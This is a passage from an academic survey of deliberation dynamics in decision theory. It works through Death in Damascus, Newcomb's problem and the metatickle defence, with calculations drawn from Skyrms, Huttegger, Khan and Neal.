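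The essay *Back to ratificationism?* says it is not obvious why an agent should become more confident that it will do an act just because the act now looks better. Huttegger's explanation is that the agent treats an act's present value as its best estimate of the value the act will have when deliberation ends. If the agent also expects to choose whichever act is better at that point, an act's higher value now is a reason to expect to choose that act. The explanation is less convincing for an agent that can foresee how the values will change.

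### The path to two thirds

Under the replicator rule, the man's credence in Aleppo changes at the rate x[U(Aleppo) − U(SQ)]. The status quo is a weighted average of the two cities, so Aleppo exceeds it by (1 − x) times the difference between them. That difference is (10 − 5x) − 10x = 10 − 15x, which gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(10 − 15x)

The rate is positive when x is between 0 and 2/3 and negative when x is between 2/3 and 1. So x approaches 2/3, where the cities are tied, from any starting point other than complete certainty. Under Harper's version of the rule, x moves from 0.5 to 0.60, 0.64, 0.65 and 0.66 in the first four steps. 0 and 1 are also equilibria, but only because this rule cannot raise an act's credence from zero.

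The endpoint does not depend on the replicator rule. Any rule that seeks the good must raise x when it is below 2/3 and lower it when it is above. If x changes continuously, it cannot get from one side to the other without passing through 2/3, where the cities are tied and x stops changing. Armendt points out that continuous deliberation in Death in Damascus therefore never swings back and forth as it does in the usual telling.

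The predictor's accuracy affects where deliberation ends. The two cities are equally good when the probability that the book lists Aleppo is 2/3. If x is the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, that probability is 0.1 + 0.8x at 90% accuracy, so x settles at about 0.71. At 60% accuracy it is 0.4 + 0.2x, which can never exceed 0.6. Aleppo is then always better, and the man becomes certain that he will go there.

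Khan puts the resting point for her own payoffs, in which going to Aleppo subtracts one point, at a credence in going of 0.474 when the predictor is right 99% of the time. This figure seems to be a slip. If q is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, staying is worth 10q and going is worth 9 − 10q. These are equal when q is 0.45, which corresponds to a credence in going of about 0.449. The two options would instead be equal at a q of 0.474 if meeting Death in Aleppo were worth 0 rather than −1.

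A real agent may have to act before its credences settle. If the man must leave while x is 0.5, Aleppo has the higher value, and if he must decide while x is 0.8, Damascus does. Armendt thinks it is rational to choose the better act by one's current beliefs, because further thought can use up time or opportunities. He sees little conflict with Joyce's demand that an agent first take account of all the available evidence, since Joyce would accept stopping early for such reasons. Frank Arntzenius, by contrast, requires a rational person to be in equilibrium all along. He regards the dynamics only as a way to show that an equilibrium exists.

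### The size of the steps

The Nash map moves the credence in separate steps, so it can jump past 2/3. At x = 0.5 Aleppo is worth 7.5 and the status quo 6.25, so g(Aleppo) is 1.25 and g(Damascus) is 0. With k = 1 the new credence is (0.5 + 1.25) / (1 + 1.25), or about 0.78. With k = 20 it is (10 + 1.25) / (20 + 1.25), or about 0.53. The following steps are:

| Step | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
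| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

With k = 20, the credence rises slowly toward 2/3. With k = 2, it overshoots once and then settles. With k = 1, the swings grow until the credence alternates between about 0.87 and 0.24 for as long as the man deliberates.

This happens because one step multiplies a small error by 1 − 20/(3k) if x is slightly above 2/3, and by 1 − 5/(3k) if x is slightly below. With k = 1 these factors are about −5.67 and −0.67, so an error that starts above 2/3 crosses to the other side and comes back nearly four times as large. With k = 2 the factors are about −2.33 and 0.17, so an error that starts above 2/3 crosses below it once, then shrinks without crossing again. The swings near 2/3 die out only if k is greater than 4/3.

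If k is zero, the man jumps straight to certainty that he will choose whichever city currently looks better, first Aleppo, then Damascus, then Aleppo again. People usually describe his predicament this way, which corresponds to the largest possible steps. Armendt notes that an agent using discrete steps can be sure of settling if, among other things, it makes its steps progressively smaller.

Whether a value of k is cautious depends on the units of utility. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on the path as dividing k by ten. Neither change affects which credences are equilibria, so the resting point is more informative than the path a particular rule takes to it.

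### Newcomb's problem always ends in two-boxing

In Newcomb's problem with the small payoffs, two-boxing is always worth 5 more than one-boxing. If x is now the credence in one-boxing, the replicator rule gives

dx/dt = −5x(1 − x)

This is negative whenever the agent is undecided, so x falls toward zero. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in the equation. With the dollar payoffs, the 5 becomes 1,000, and x still falls.

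Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent starts with a credence of 0.9 that it will take one box. Harper's version of the rule lowers this credence to 0.85, 0.78 and 0.69 in the first three steps. The agent also becomes less confident that the opaque box contains the money, and the value of the status quo falls from 9.5 toward 5.

Other continuous rules that seek the good lead to the same result. The credence in two-boxing keeps rising while it is below 1, and it cannot settle at an intermediate value because the two acts never have equal expected utility. The only exception is an agent that starts out certain of one-boxing and uses a rule, such as the replicator rule, that cannot raise a credence from zero. Under the Nash map, even an agent that starts out certain of one-boxing ends up taking both boxes.

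### When the starting point matters

Deliberation can also reinforce whatever the agent was already inclined to do. In the Nice Demon problem a perfect predictor rewards the act that it predicted, with 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2. Let y be the credence in Act 2. Act 2 is worth 2y and Act 1 is worth 1 − y, so the replicator rule gives

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3y − 1)

If y starts above 1/3, it rises to 1 and the agent does the better act, but if it starts below 1/3, it falls to 0 and the agent does the worse one. With Harper's rule, an agent that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.47, then 0.61, then 0.83, while an agent that starts at 0.3 moves to 0.27, then 0.21, then 0.13. The two agents have the same desires and the same beliefs about the demon, and differ only in their initial guesses about what they will do.

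The starting points that lead to an attractor make up its basin. The basin of Act 2 is everything above 1/3, and the basin of Act 1 is everything below it. An agent at exactly 1/3 would stay there, but the slightest disturbance would send it toward one of the two acts, so 1/3 is an equilibrium but not an attractor. Act 1, the worse attractor, exists only because the demon is so reliable. If the demon were right less than two thirds of the time, the probability that it had predicted Act 2 would always be above 1/3, and every deliberation would end in Act 2.

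An agent that starts out evenly divided does well in this problem, but *Back to ratificationism?* observes that this is not true of every problem. Suppose Act 1 instead pays 1.5 whatever the demon predicted. Act 2 is then better only when y is above 3/4. An agent that starts at 1/2 ends with 1.5, although it would have got 2 if it had started with more confidence in Act 2. The essay compares this agent with one that looks for the best equilibrium and jumps straight to it. The second agent does better, but nothing it has learned justifies the jump, whereas in Skyrms's model every change is a response to evidence.

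Large basins of attraction can also count in favour of the model. In the essay's problem with a black and a white box, opening neither is the only ratifiable act, though it pays just one cent. For that act to have the highest causal value, the agent's credence in opening the black box must be below about one in a hundred million, and its credence in opening the white box below about one in a hundred thousand. From nearly every other starting point, the agent ends up undecided between the two boxes but strongly inclined toward the white one. Deliberation dynamics therefore avoids this bad result of a strict ratifiability rule, unless the agent begins almost certain that it will open neither box.

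Harper thinks the model's dependence on starting points is a serious gap when it is applied to games. Skyrms assumes that each player knows the other's initial credences and rule, and so can reproduce the other's calculations. The players have then both stopped deliberating exactly when they are in a Nash equilibrium. In one of Harper's examples, the first player can stop the game and receive 0.6, or continue by playing Left or Right. If the game continues, the second player chooses "left" or "right" without having seen the move, and wants to match it. If the first player plays Left, they get 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If they play Right, they get 0.2 for a match and 0.8 otherwise.

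If the players begin with equal credences, Left and Right are worth 0.5 each to the first player, so the credence in stopping rises from 1/3 to 0.375 in one step and continues toward 1. The second player finds Left and Right equally likely throughout and never comes to favor either answer. Harper argues that rational players would do better. A first player who meant to play Right would expect a matching answer and would prefer to stop. The second player should therefore assume that anyone who continues has played Left, and should answer "left", which gives the first player 1. The dynamics can reach this result only from different starting credences, and justifying those requires the kind of reasoning about the game that the dynamics was meant to replace.

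Harper also found a problem with how players learn from each other in this model. In two successive steps of another game, the first player's credence in an act is 0.545 and then 0.624, while the second player's credence in a certain reply is 0.692 and then 0.782. If the players were following Jeffrey's rule, the probability of the reply given the act would be the same at both steps. Solving for that probability gives about 1.2, which is impossible. The rule works in the one-person problems above because the agent has a fixed opinion about the predictor's accuracy.

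### Structural stability

Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, argue against CDT because it sometimes makes what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, depend on what she believes she will do, a feature they call Decision Dependence. The Nice Demon problem is self-reinforcing in their sense, since leaning toward either act can make that act better, while Death in Damascus is self-frustrating.

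In Gallow's example of a self-frustrating decision, which involves no predictor, a time traveller wants to save an ancient library and can stop one of two Roman generals. One of them has orders to start the fire, but the traveller does not know which. History books record that the library burned, and the past cannot change. So if the traveller stops one general, the other must have had the orders. Whichever general the traveller is about to stop, stopping the other would be better.

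Lauro and Huttegger (2020), in *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, reply that two kinds of instability undermine Hare and Hedden's argument. The familiar kind is decision instability. The other is structural instability, a term from the mathematics of changing systems. A system is structurally unstable if a tiny change in its equations alters the general character of its behaviour, for example by turning a loop into a path that comes to rest. In a structurally unstable decision problem, the agent's beliefs and desires do not fully determine how deliberation will go.

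A problem with three acts shows what can happen. A perfect predictor has set the payoffs as follows:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | −1 | b |
| Act B | b | 0 | −1 |
| Act C | −1 | b | 0 |

An agent that leans toward A finds B attractive, an agent that leans toward B finds C attractive, and an agent that leans toward C finds A attractive. Let x, y and z be the credences in A, B and C. Under the replicator rule, the logarithm of the product xyz changes at the rate

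(b − 1)[1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)]

The part in square brackets is zero when the three credences are equal and positive otherwise. The product is largest when the credences are equal. So if b is greater than 1, the agent's credences spiral in toward equality. If b is less than 1, they spiral outward, and the agent comes close to certainty about each act in turn. If b is 1, the product never changes, and the credences cycle for ever without spiralling in or out.

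The case where b equals 1 is structurally unstable. Raising b to 1.01 makes the agent settle, and so does adding a slight pull toward equal credences to the rule. CDT gives the value of each act but no rule for revising credences, so an objection to CDT that relied on the endless circling would depend on an assumption that isn't part of CDT.

This reply is limited because not every case of Decision Dependence is so sensitive to small changes in the payoffs. If we lower the Nice Demon's larger reward from 2 to 1.9, the boundary between the basins moves from 0.333 to about 0.345, but there are still two attractors, and which one the agent reaches still depends on the starting point. Death in Damascus also keeps a single resting point near 2/3 when the payoffs change slightly. Anyone who objects to advice that depends on the agent's expectations can still cite the Nice Demon, where structural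 instability is no defence of CDT.

### Can an agent predict its own choice?

The loop begins with the agent's credences about its own acts, but some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can have such credences. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that it is absurd to have subjective probabilities for things one can bring about as one pleases. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction", and objected to CDT because it seemed to need such probabilities.

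*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002) by Wlodek Rabinowicz explains an argument against assigning credences to one's own options while deliberating. The argument treats a credence as a betting rate, so someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white by an amount worth $1. He should pay up to $4 for a bet that pays $5 if he orders white, because he can then order white, and the $5 covers both the bet and the $1 he loses by not having red. This implies a credence of 0.8 in white. But he should pay at most $1 for a bet that pays $2, which implies 0.5, and nothing for a bet that pays $1. The price he will pay depends on what he could gain by changing his order, so it doesn't measure how likely he thought he was to order white.

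The offer of the bet changes the diner's reasons for choosing, so the example shows that bets are a poor way to measure credences about one's own acts. It doesn't show that there are no such credences. Joyce similarly replied to Levi that the argument relies on a mistaken view of how to measure belief.

Spohn and Levi also thought that these credences would be useless to the agent even if it had them. It would be a mistake to reason "I will probably do this, so I should do it." The online essay *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes someone, apparently Joyce, who agrees that this is a mistake but sees no need to ban act credences to prevent it. We only have to keep an act's probability out of the calculation of its expected utility.

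In deliberation dynamics, an agent's credence about which act they will choose affects the expected utilities only because, like any other evidence about the prediction, it helps the agent estimate what was predicted. If the man in Damascus could read Death's book, he would know which city it listed, and his credence about where he would go would not affect the expected utility of going to either city.

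Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* reconstructs in detail a further argument of Levi's. Suppose an agent has credences about its options and is certain that it will choose rationally. Then it must be certain that it will not choose any irrational option. Levi held that an option is open to an agent only if the agent regards it as a serious possibility, so only rational options would be open, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out.

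The ratifiability lemma also starts with an agent that knows how it will choose and gives some acts probability zero. Hájek rejects several of Levi's steps, arguing that rational agents need not be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are certain, they may not have worked out which option is rational, so the other options remain possible as far as they know. An agent may also be able to do something it is certain it will not do. For example, a diner who has settled on red wine could still order white.

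The second reply matters most for Skyrms's model, in which the agent expects to do what is best and deliberates to find out what that is. But it applies only to agents that need time to think. Hájek says an agent that saw the answer immediately would not deliberate.

The philosopher Huw Price argued that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what it will choose. Hájek thinks it usually has more evidence than anyone else. It can remember what it did in similar situations, as an observer could, and it may also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can detect. He also objects to banning credences about one's own choice during deliberation. Someone might think on Monday that she is as likely to order red wine as white on Friday. Under such a ban, her credence would have to disappear when she began to consider the menu and return once she had decided, although she had learned nothing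 that could justify either change.

Rabinowicz distinguished two versions of Levi's thesis. The strong version forbids assigning any probabilities to the options, while the weak one forbids only probabilities of zero and one. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi rejected the weak version as false and stood by the view that Rabinowicz had criticised. Only the strong version is a problem for deliberation dynamics. Under the replicator rule, an agent that starts undecided can get arbitrarily close to certainty but never reaches it in finite time, so it satisfies the weak version throughout deliberation.

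More recently, Price has suggested that a deliberating agent may have these credences as long as they do not guide its decision. Hájek replies that in accounts like Skyrms's they are central to the decision, and that deliberating largely consists of revising them. He also points out that a ban on them would also rule out credences about anything the agent believes is tied to its choice. The man who trusts Death's book completely could not assign a probability to its listing Aleppo, because he would then have the same probability for going there. Without that probability, he could not use the causal formula to calculate a value for either city.

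## When evidential deliberation ends in two-boxing

In Newcomb's problem, causal deliberation ends in two-boxing from almost any starting point. An evidential agent begins with a reason to take one box, because one-boxing is good evidence that the opaque box is full. But it also learns about itself as it deliberates. Some philosophers have argued that, with enough self-knowledge, the agent would get no further evidence about the prediction from its own act, and EDT would then favour two-boxing too.

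Whether deliberation ends in two-boxing depends on the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box and the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. We call the difference between these probabilities the gap.

### The metatickle defence

Khan introduces the argument with a medical case in which smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Someone who likes cigarettes then has no reason to give them up. EDT seems to tell her to abstain anyway, because smoking is evidence that she has the gene. The usual defence of EDT is that the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", which she can feel before she decides. Once she notices the craving, she already has that evidence, and smoking adds no more.

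Newcomb's problem has no such sensation. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute, a metatickle, which is its knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. If a predictor can forecast the agent's choice, some feature of the agent presumably influences both the prediction and the act. Eells assumed that in a rational agent this common cause can affect the act only by way of the agent's beliefs and desires. Let C be the common cause, A an act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. The assumption is then

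P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires assigns T probability 1, so conditioning on T changes nothing, and P(A | C) = P(A | not C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A). The act is therefore no evidence about the common cause, and so none about the prediction.

Evidential deliberation can end in two-boxing even if the predictor is right 90% of the time. Suppose 200 people face Newcomb's problem. The beliefs and desires of 100 of them favour one-boxing, and 90 of these take one box. The beliefs and desires of the other 100 favour two-boxing, and only 10 of these take one box. The predictor can tell the groups apart, and fills the box for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. Of the 100 people who take one box, 90 find it full. Of the 100 who take both, only 10 do. But a woman who knows that she is in the first group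 also knows that her box is full whichever act she chooses. The evidential and causal formulas therefore give the same values for her acts, and two-boxing is better.

In 1981 Jeffrey gave a version of the argument that does not mention common causes. He held that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, and that once it knows these, its act provides no further evidence. As Sobel describes the process Eells had in mind, the agent calculates the evidential values, leans toward one act, and recalculates the values given that leaning. Huttegger thinks that Eells and Jeffrey treated deliberation too casually and, in particular, that their basic arguments leave it unclear how an agent gets from its initial beliefs to final ones that make its act uninformative.

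### Deliberation with a fixed gap

In the problem with small payoffs, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 5. The evidential values are therefore

V(one box) = 10 × P(full | one box)

V(both boxes) = 5 + 10 × P(full | both boxes)

One-boxing is worth more when the gap is above 1/2. With the dollar payoffs, it is worth more when the gap is above 0.001.

The simplest assumption is that deliberation leaves the gap alone. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the gap stays at 0.8, and one-boxing remains worth 9 and two-boxing 6, whatever the agent expects to do. Let p be its credence in two-boxing. The replicator rule, with evidential values in place of causal ones, gives

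dp/dt = −3p(1 − p)

So p falls toward zero unless the agent starts certain that it will two-box. For a causal agent, the −3 would be +5, and p would rise.

Huttegger points out that a fixed gap conflicts with the metatickle defence. A fixed gap implies that the agent learns only about its probable act, whereas Eells's agent also learns about the beliefs and desires behind the act, and the gap should shrink as it does.

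### A gap that shrinks near certainty

In 1982, Skyrms compared evidential and causal deliberation, assuming that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as the agent approaches certainty about either act. The gap can still be large while the agent is undecided. According to Harper, Skyrms's work on deliberation dynamics began with this comparison.

A simple formula that behaves this way is

gap = 3.6p(1 − p)

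This formula is only an illustration, and is not Skyrms's own. If the predictor is equally accurate for both acts, it gives these values:

| Credence in two-boxing | Gap | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 6.62 | 8.38 |
| 1/6 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.90 | 9.50 | 5.50 |
| 5/6 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 6.62 | 8.38 |

The acts tie at p = 1/6 and p = 5/6, where the gap is 1/2. Between these points one-boxing is better, so p falls. Below 1/6 and above 5/6 two-boxing is better, so p rises. So 1/6 is an attractor, while the tie at 5/6 is unstable and separates the basin of 1/6 from that of two-boxing. Under the step-by-step version of the replicator rule, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 moves to 0.37, 0.27, 0.22 and then 0.19. One that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and then 0.97.

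An undecided agent that starts less than 5/6 confident that it will take both boxes therefore never makes up its mind. It expects to take one box, but if it becomes more confident of this, the gap shrinks further and two-boxing starts to look better. Huttegger quotes Skyrms's description of such an agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The agent ends up taking both boxes only if its confidence in doing so starts above 5/6.

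The dollar payoffs make this outcome much rarer. With them, the acts tie at a gap of 0.001, and the same formula puts the stable point at a credence in two-boxing of about 1 in 3,600. The agent would end in two-boxing only if it started with a credence in one-boxing below 1 in 3,600.

The exact formula does not matter much, because any gap that is zero at both extremes, changes continuously, and exceeds 1/2 somewhere in between must equal 1/2 at least twice. Skyrms's model therefore does not reconcile the two theories, since an evidential agent stuck at a tie considers one-boxing as good as two-boxing, while a causal agent never considers it permissible.

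### Urgency to act

Eells replied in 1984 with his own model. He kept the assumption that the gap vanishes near certainty, but dropped the rule that credence always moves toward the act that is currently worth more. His agent can also feel some urgency to decide, which makes it avoid indecision late in deliberation. By the moment of choice it is nearly certain what it will do, so the gap is close to zero. Eells concluded that the agent would take both boxes.

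Huttegger objects that EDT works with an agent's preferences among outcomes, and impatience is not part of those preferences. An agent that decides out of impatience is following a new theory that borrows from EDT, so its choice does not show that EDT agrees with CDT. He also doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing rather than one-boxing. The illustration above supports this doubt. An agent resting at 1/6 is much closer to certainty about one-boxing than to certainty about two-boxing, so a simple push toward the nearer extreme would make it take one box. If it recalculated there, two-boxing would look better, but moving toward two-boxing would only bring it back to 1/6.

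### A gap that closes by itself

Huttegger makes the opposite change. He keeps the rule that the better act gains credence but drops the assumption that the gap depends on how certain the agent is. An agent could know its own beliefs and desires very well and still be undecided. But in Skyrms's model, an undecided agent can stop deliberating while its act is still evidence about the prediction. Huttegger thinks this departs from what Eells meant by a metatickle.

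In Huttegger's model, the gap closes through a separate process that he calls the independence dynamics. As the agent learns about itself, the probability that the box is full given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing move toward each other, whatever the agent currently expects to do. Once the two probabilities are equal, they stay equal. He calls the set of states in which they are equal the Eells-Jeffrey manifold.

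In the simplest version, the two probabilities always add up to 1. We can then represent each stage of deliberation as a point in a square, where the horizontal position is the credence in two-boxing and the height is the probability that the box is full given two-boxing. The point moves as follows:

- Along the bottom edge the predictor is always right, so one-boxing is better and the point moves left.
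- Along the top edge the predictor is always wrong, so two-boxing is better and the point moves right.
- On the left and right edges the agent is certain of its act, and the independence dynamics moves the point toward the middle height.
- On the horizontal line at the middle height the act is no evidence about the box, so two-boxing is better and the point moves right.

A path that starts low in the square may head left at first, toward one-boxing. But it also rises, and the gap shrinks. Before the path reaches the middle line, the gap is small enough that two-boxing is better, so the path turns right. Every path that starts inside the square ends at the middle of the right edge, where the agent is certain it will take both boxes.

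A calculation with the small payoffs shows the turn. Suppose the gap starts at 0.8 and has shrunk to 0.8e^(−t) after time t. The replicator rule then gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(5 − 8e^(−t))

If the agent starts evenly divided, its credence in two-boxing falls to 0.34 by t = 0.47, when the gap reaches 1/2. The credence then rises to 0.49 at t = 1, 0.96 at t = 2 and more than 0.999 at t = 3.

If the gap closes ten times as slowly, the agent's credence that it will two-box falls to about 0.0015 before it starts to rise. With unlimited time the agent still ends in two-boxing, but if it had to act at the turning point, it would almost certainly take one box. Huttegger's result concerns where deliberation ends, and an agent that has to act sooner may not reach that point.

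The path passes through a tie between the acts, where Skyrms's agent would have stopped. Huttegger sees no reason for a rational agent to stop deliberating there, because its act is still correlated with the prediction and it may have more to learn. Even if the independence dynamics did pause at the tie, any further narrowing of the gap would make two-boxing better and restart deliberation.

In this version the agent ends up thinking that the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, but only because the two probabilities have to add up to 1. If they can vary separately, the square becomes a cube, and deliberation can end with other beliefs about the box, such as that it is empty whatever the agent does. Khan notes that these differences affect only how much the agent expects to win, since it takes both boxes in every case.

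The gap only has to close partway, and how far depends on the payoffs. With the small payoffs it must fall below 1/2, so an agent that ends up thinking the predictor is 70% accurate, a gap of 0.4, will take both boxes. With the dollar payoffs of the original problem it must fall below 0.001, which means the agent must think the predictor is less than 50.05% accurate. An evidential agent therefore needs almost complete self-knowledge before it will take both boxes in that version.

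Huttegger's model assumes that self-knowledge closes the gap, after which evidential and causal decision theory automatically agree. Its contribution is to show that the agent cannot get permanently stuck before then. The model leaves open which agents can expect the gap to close.

### Acting with integrity

Huttegger argues that the gap should close for agents that act with integrity. An agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and a decision rule that it regards as correct. If the agent has access to all three, deliberation can in principle reveal everything its act would reveal.

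An agent might instead believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can discover. Huttegger does not think this belief is irrational. But the agent then believes that hidden factors influence its choice, so it has to treat its act partly as a sign of something it cannot see, as an observer would. The gap may then remain wide, and the agent may end up taking one box.

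The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that a person's present choice is never evidence, for that person at that time, about the past. If he was right, EDT would always recommend two-boxing, because the prediction lies in the past. Huttegger makes a weaker claim, limited to agents that act with integrity.

David Lewis objected to the metatickle defence in 1981. He accepted that a fully rational agent could not face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should also guide partly rational agents. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. For these agents, EDT may still recommend one-boxing.

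Huttegger replies that we should compare the theories as guides for agents that can follow them. CDT is demanding too, since it requires credences about every causal relationship that matters to the decision. He also cites the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who argued that access to one's own beliefs does not have to be conscious or easy to put into words.

This reply justifies studying ideal agents but, as Huttegger accepts, it leaves some conflict in Lewis's cases. A causal agent takes both boxes even if hidden factors influence its choice. Huttegger adds that in that case the agent may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons, because it does not believe that its own reasons fully determine what it does. Anyone who thinks that two-boxing is right for every agent still has grounds to prefer CDT, because CDT recommends two-boxing even to agents who lack self-knowledge.

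### Can an agent know itself and still trust the predictor?

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) defines Newcomb's problem in a way that rules out an informative metatickle. Nothing the agent knows while deliberating may change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, whichever act it supposes it will choose. This covers private facts, such as an initial inclination to take one box or an argument that has just come to mind. If the accuracy is R, the gap stays at 2R − 1 throughout deliberation, so an evidential agent ends up taking one box if R is high enough.

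On this definition, an agent whose gap closes no longer faces Newcomb's problem. Huttegger's result and Neal's condition are compatible because they describe agents that learn different things. But they raise the question of whether someone who knows her own mind well could reasonably keep trusting the predictor.

Neal thinks this is possible, and describes a predictor that could exist with present technology. It sorts people into categories using facts such as their height, birthplace, education and brain volume, and has data on the proportion of each category that takes one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 14% of the first. It is then right about 77% of the time, both for people who take one box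 and for people who take two.

If a participant knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she can work out the chance that her box is full before she chooses, and her choice gives her no further evidence about the box. But if she does not know her category, which is plausible when it depends on something like brain volume, her choice is evidence of which one she is in, so she can reasonably apply the 77% figure to herself.

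Neal considers private knowledge, including knowledge of one's own deliberation, the biggest threat to his condition. A participant who thinks of an unusual argument for two-boxing may doubt that statistics about other people apply to her. To study this, Neal supposes that she knows she has a trait the predictor doesn't know about. In one set of calculations, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall. She should still put its accuracy at 70% if half the population shares her trait, but at about 56% if only 20% do. With the dollar payoffs in the original problem, EDT would recommend one-boxing at either figure.

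Neal also challenges Eells's assumption that the common cause works only through beliefs and desires. In Newcomb's problem the participants all want money and believe the same things about the set-up. He infers that their choices differ because they use different decision rules, or apply the same rule with different degrees of skill. Eells had argued that a common cause cannot affect which rule a rational agent uses. Neal replies that this requires every participant to have worked out the correct rule already, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem shows that many people get the rule wrong.

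The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, raised a related difficulty about two prisoners who share a way of reasoning that involves some chance. One of them may know her beliefs, her desires and her inclination at every stage, and still not know what she will decide until she decides. Until then, each possible decision remains evidence about what her partner will do. An agent could try to answer Neal's objection by learning which decision rule it uses, but that would not answer Ahmed's. If the same reasoning can lead to either decision, the agent gets some of the evidence only by deciding, so the gap cannot close completely before then.

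Although his condition keeps the gap open, Neal thinks that people should take both boxes when the predictor relies on categories. His reasons are causal, and he suspects that the tickle defence is an attempt to remove causality from people's reasoning after the fact. To support the causal view, he describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. The participants know that either 80% or 20% of the population takes one box, but not which. The opaque box is full if the figure is 80% and empty if it is 20%. A typical participant who takes one box should become 80% confident that it is full, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Yet two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, so nobody can object to two-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer.

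Neal reaches the opposite conclusion about a nearly perfect predictor. He thinks such accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, and the simulation would be conscious. A person making the choice could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half and wants the real participant to do well. Taking one box costs $1,000 if she is real, but causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box if she is simulated. One-boxing is worth $499,500 more on average, so both CDT and EDT recommend it. Neal notes that a predictor could copy an AI program exactly, but he treats that as a different problem, which may have a different answer.

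### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem two-boxing is better in every state, so an evidential agent prefers it once the states are equally probable conditional on either act. Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where neither act is better in every state. In her version, staying in Damascus gives the agent 10 points if she avoids Death and 0 if she doesn't. Fleeing to Aleppo gives her one point less in each case, 9 or −1.

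Khan writes P(S2|A1) for the probability that Death is in Aleppo if the man stays, and P(S2|A2) for the probability that Death is there if he flees. The evidential values are

V(stay) = 10 × P(S2|A1)

V(flee) = 9 − 10 × P(S2|A2)

These are equal when P(S2|A1) + P(S2|A2) = 0.9. If we plot the two probabilities and the man's credence in fleeing along three axes, the points that satisfy this equation form a plane, which Khan calls the plane of indifference. Staying is better when the sum is above 0.9, and fleeing is better when it is below.

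She then supposes that the two probabilities move toward each other at the same speed and meet at their average. She finds this more plausible than one moving all the way to the other, because the man has no reason to trust either figure more. One rises by as much as the other falls, so their sum stays constant and deliberation cannot cross the plane.

If Death is right 99% of the time, the probabilities start at 0.01 and 0.99, which sum to 1. Both end at 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, so the man becomes certain that he will stay. If Death is worse at predicting that he will flee, the probabilities might start at 0.05 and 0.75. Both then end at 0.4, where staying is worth 4 and fleeing 5, so he becomes certain that he will flee. Starting points on opposite sides of the plane therefore lead to opposite acts. If he starts on the plane, the acts remain tied and his credence in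 fleeing never changes.

In Newcomb's problem, the acts tie when the difference between the two probabilities equals a certain positive value. The independence dynamics reduces that difference to zero, so an agent that starts out favouring one-boxing must pass the tie and come to favour two-boxing. In Death in Damascus, the tie depends on the sum of the two probabilities, which may stay the same as their difference shrinks.

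Khan compares the evidential agent with a causal agent that keeps trusting the prediction. With her payoffs and a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the causal agent's credence in fleeing settles at about 0.449, not the 0.474 she gives.

The evidential agent could end at the same credence if it started there, on the plane, but then deliberation would have contributed nothing. Otherwise, the two probabilities would have to change at different speeds, and the gap between them would have to close exactly when the agent had that credence and its acts were tied. Khan thinks such an agreement would be contrived.

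Sobel (1991) had already argued for a similar limit in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*. He held that ideal evidential and causal agents would choose differently from each other in some Newcomb problems where no act is better in every state, even if they attend to their metatickles.

Some of the disagreement that Khan finds, however, comes from giving the two agents different amounts of self-knowledge. The causal agent at 0.449 still believes that Death is right 99% of the time, while the evidential agent no longer treats its act as evidence. If the causal agent's two probabilities also moved from 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.5, it would give Death an even chance of being in Aleppo whatever it expected to do. Staying would then be worth 5 and fleeing 4, so it too would become certain that it would stay. The causal agent remains undecided in Khan's comparison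 only because it still treats its own leanings as evidence of where Death is.

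## What it means to settle on a mixed intention

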